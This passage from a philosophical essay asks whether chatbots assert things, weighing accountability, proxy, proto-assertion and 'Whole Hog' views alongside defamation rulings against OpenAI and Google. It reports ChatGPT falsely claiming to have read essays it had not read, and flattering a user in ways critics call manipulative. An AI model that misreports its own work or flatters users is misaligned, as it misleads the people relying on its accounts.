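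Not all of Guinzburg's complaints are about falsehood. The output offered to draft her letter, and she noted that she had never asked for help with writing. An offer is neither true nor false. Stone and Stojnić think such offers encourage people to keep using the product, and that extravagant flattery would be manipulative even if a future system did find the essays stunning. These criticisms still depend on what the output means, but they don't show that ChatGPT asserted anything, just as complaining about a false label doesn't imply that the bottle asserted anything.

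### Whether the chatbot says it

The case against chatbot assertion is strongest when it relies on accountability, because we can check who answers for a false claim more easily than whether a network has intentions. In "AI Assertion", Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn require that an asserter's output have the function of describing how things are, and that the people it deals with be able to sanction it. They think that training for accuracy may allow a language model to meet the first requirement, but that it still fails the second. If Luke keeps getting logicians wrong, his classmates will stop believing him, and he will be worse off. Users can stop believing a chatbot too, but it is hard to see how that would make the chatbot worse off.

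anotherpanacea describes a lawyer called Lee whose brief cited *Matter of Bourguignon*, a case that doesn't exist. A court could sanction Lee for failing to look the case up, and the profession could disbar her. The model that produces such a citation has no licence to lose.

One objection is that people often make claims that nobody will hold them to. A stranger on a train who gives you a false name and gets off at the next stop has lied to you, even if you never find out. Butlin and Viebahn can answer that the stranger is at least the kind of being that others can sanction. But it is less clear that a chatbot can't be sanctioned. Developers retrain models whose answers get poor ratings, which looks a little like punishment. Whether it is a sanction depends on whether anything can go well or badly for the model, so the argument from accountability doesn't entirely avoid questions about the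 model's mind.

If the chatbot can't be held responsible for the claim, perhaps the company behind it can. Philip Nickel, and later Green and Jan Michel, argued that older text-generating programs can speak as proxies for the people who build and run them. When a bank's software prints that your account is overdrawn, the bank has told you so, although no employee wrote the sentence. The view fits some chatbots well, since a passenger who asks an airline's website about fares is asking the airline. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

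The main difficulty is again that nobody at the company decides what a general-purpose chatbot should say. This objection isn't conclusive, because a spokesperson can also commit a company to something its directors never thought of. But companies choose spokespeople to speak for them, whereas the makers of general-purpose chatbots warn users that the output may be wrong. Two users of the same system may also get opposite answers about whether Peano proved the theorem, and it would be strange to conclude that the company had asserted both. Proxy assertion therefore seems to depend on how a company presents its chatbot, and it fits an airline chatbot's statements about fares better than it fits Guinzburg's essays.

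Some philosophers look for a status between full assertion and no assertion at all. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, in "Chatting with Bots", argue that chatbots make "proto-assertions". They draw this idea from how children learn to assert. A very young child who says "doggy" when a cat walks past has done more than make a noise, but we don't hold the child to the claim as we would an adult. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) defends a middle position about conversation. It argues that an exchange with a chatbot is a real conversation, not a simulation, but it doesn't credit the system with consciousness or subjective intentionality. Green, more cautiously, leaves open whether models perform illocutionary acts.

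These positions account for the fact that users can question a chatbot, correct it and get a relevant reply, which they can't do with a parrot. But we treat the child's "doggy" as a step towards assertion partly because the child is learning to take responsibility for what it says. If chatbots are not on the way to anything similar, "proto-assertion" may only be an accurate label for output that resembles assertion in some respects and not in others, which would leave the problem unsolved.

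### The Whole Hog Thesis

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject all such intermediate views. Their Whole Hog Thesis is that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" on a par with humans. On this view, it makes assertions, asks questions and gives commands, and it has beliefs, desires and plans. They leave consciousness out of the discussion.

Cappelen and Dever start with what they regard as plain observation. If we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and correctly answers Paris. If it attributes a book by Gareth Evans to John McDowell and we object, it acknowledges the mistake. They then connect these abilities to others. Anything that answers questions performs speech acts, which are actions, and anything that acts has intentions and therefore goals. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about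 it, and therefore believes them. They conclude that ChatGPT has all the mental states that people have supposed it lacks.

Each step of the argument is hard to reject on its own. Most users would readily make the opening observation, and each connection sounds right when we apply it to people. Blunders do not refute the argument. Cappelen and Dever point out that children make things up, give irrelevant answers and refuse to defend what they have said, yet nobody concludes that children have no minds. Guinzburg's experience is not a counterexample either, since a person who praises essays without opening them is still a speaker.

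The weak point is the word "answers". A program that stores a list of countries with their capitals could display "Paris" when someone types in the question about France. It would reliably give correct answers, so by the same chain of reasoning it would have knowledge, intentions and goals. Cappelen and Dever devote a chapter to the charge that such talk about ChatGPT is only loose or metaphorical. They could say that ChatGPT understands the question and the program doesn't. But they also hold that their conclusions don't depend on how ChatGPT works inside, so the difference has to lie in what the two systems can do. ChatGPT can do far more, but it isn't obvious why giving a wider range of correct answers should give a system goals if giving a narrow range doesn't.

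Stone and Stojnić object that the thesis doesn't explain its most important notion, communicative intention. We know a good deal about how ChatGPT selects its text, but Cappelen and Dever don't say what in that process would be a communicative intention. The chain also contains no step from answering to being responsible for the answer. If assertion is a commitment that one answers for, having every mental state on Cappelen and Dever's list would not settle whether a system had asserted anything.

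The thesis raises a question that the other positions don't. If ChatGPT told Guinzburg that it had read every word, it may have lied, been wrong about itself, or not cared whether this was true.

### When people call it a lie

Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether ordinary people would say that a machine lies. Markus Kneer, in "Can a Robot Lie?" (2021), gave participants stories about verbal deception by either a human or a robot. Participants attributed an intention to deceive and called the statement a lie about as readily for the robot as for the human, and they blamed the two to a similar extent.

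In a 2024 study, Andres Rosero and colleagues had 498 people each read one of three stories about a robot. In one, the robot told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would soon be home. In another, a shop robot falsely complained of pain while moving furniture. In the third, a cleaning robot secretly filmed a visitor. Participants disapproved most of the cleaning robot and rated its behaviour the most deceptive.

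This result is a reason not to treat a judgement of deception as a judgement about assertion, because the cleaning robot, like the person who planted the handkerchief, didn't say anything. Participants may have been thinking of whoever installed the camera, in which case they were blaming a person for what a machine did.

Kneer's result bears more directly on assertion, since a lie is usually a false assertion. But a story about a robot that deceives someone invites readers to treat the robot as having beliefs and purposes. Guinzburg received ChatGPT's output without a narrator explaining what the system was trying to achieve. A better test would describe only the output and how the software produced it, then ask whether anyone had lied. Even then, we would learn only how people use the word "lie". That matters for Cappelen and Dever, whose argument relies on ordinary descriptions, but most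 people might use the word loosely of machines, as they do when they say that a clock is telling the wrong time.

### False accusations in court

Courts have to decide who is responsible for a false statement even if philosophers disagree about who made it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes *Walters v. OpenAI* as apparently the first lawsuit to allege defamation by a chatbot. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against him without a trial.

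Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, sets out the court's three grounds. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating facts about Walters, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover. Riehl had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, Riehl also knew that his version of ChatGPT predated the lawsuit, and he established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

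None of the three grounds is that the output was meaningless or wasn't about Walters. The ground about the reasonable reader comes closest to the difference between a false sentence and a false assertion. Under Georgia law, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), readers must be able to understand the statement as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff". A line in a novel can be false of a real person and still fail that test, because nobody is presenting it as fact. But a warning alone doesn't always stop a statement from being presented as fact. A neighbour who admits to often being wrong, and then says that the treasurer stole the money, has still accused the treasurer. The court also took into account what Riehl knew about ChatGPT and the lawsuit. Tedone expects the court's assumption about readers to become harder to defend as people rely more on chatbots.

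In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court refused to apply *Walters* at an early stage of a similar case. The activist Robby Starbuck sued over 22 outputs from Google's AI products between August and October 2025, several of which stated that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck hadn't identified who received the outputs and hadn't alleged enough to show malice or damages. It didn't argue that the outputs were true. Judge Meghan Adams denied the request on 24 July 2026. She held that *Walters* did not require dismissal, because the Georgia court had ruled only after the parties had gathered evidence about what Riehl knew and which warnings he saw.

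Delaware law requires that a defamatory statement refer to the plaintiff, so a judge who thought a machine's words refer to nobody would have had a simple reason to dismiss the case. But Google had agreed, for purposes of its request, that an AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on the question.

The opinion is more definite about whose state of mind matters. Starbuck is a public figure, so he must eventually prove that a person at Google who was responsible for the publication knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. The chatbot's own beliefs, if it has any, don't count. Starbuck says he warned the company before any of the 22 outputs appeared, which would be relevant to what its employees knew.

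Starbuck also relies on the chatbot's own output, a theory that *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses. According to the complaint, Google's AI "admitted" that it was deliberately biased against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that Starbuck wanted the court to believe a system that, by his own account, constantly made things up about him. Adams called the theory sensational but declined to rule out, before any evidence was submitted, that the system could examine its own design and report it accurately.

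An admission normally has weight because the person making it is in a position to know and has something to lose. Neither is established here. Guinzburg's exchange is a reason for caution, since ChatGPT's output about what it had read was wrong even after she had caught an earlier error. But an output, like a cash register printout, could be good evidence without being an assertion if Google's records showed that it came from an actual count of users.

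German law has come closer to treating a model's output as the company's own speech. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich granted the publisher an interim injunction and held Google directly liable, as Vetrugno (2026) reports in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. According to the court's published headnotes (LG München I, 2026), the overviews are Google's own content rather than mere search results, so Google can't claim the protection the law gives search engines. Google is challenging the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

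Liability doesn't require assertion by proxy, although this looks like a case of it. The law firm SKW Schwarz explains that a provider in this position is in principle liable "as if it had authored the content itself". A court can treat Google as the author without deciding that Google, or anything else, told readers that the publisher was running a scam. A newspaper can also be liable for printing a reader's defamatory letter. In that case the reader made the accusation, but there may be no one who made the accusation in the overview.
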